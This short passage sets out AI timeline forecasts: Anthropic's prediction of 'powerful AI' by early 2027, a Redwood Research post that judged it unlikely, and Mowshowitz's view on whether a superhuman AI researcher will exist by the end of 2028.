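The earliest forecasts will soon be tested. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered unlikely. Mowshowitz says that, without an attempt to slow down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.
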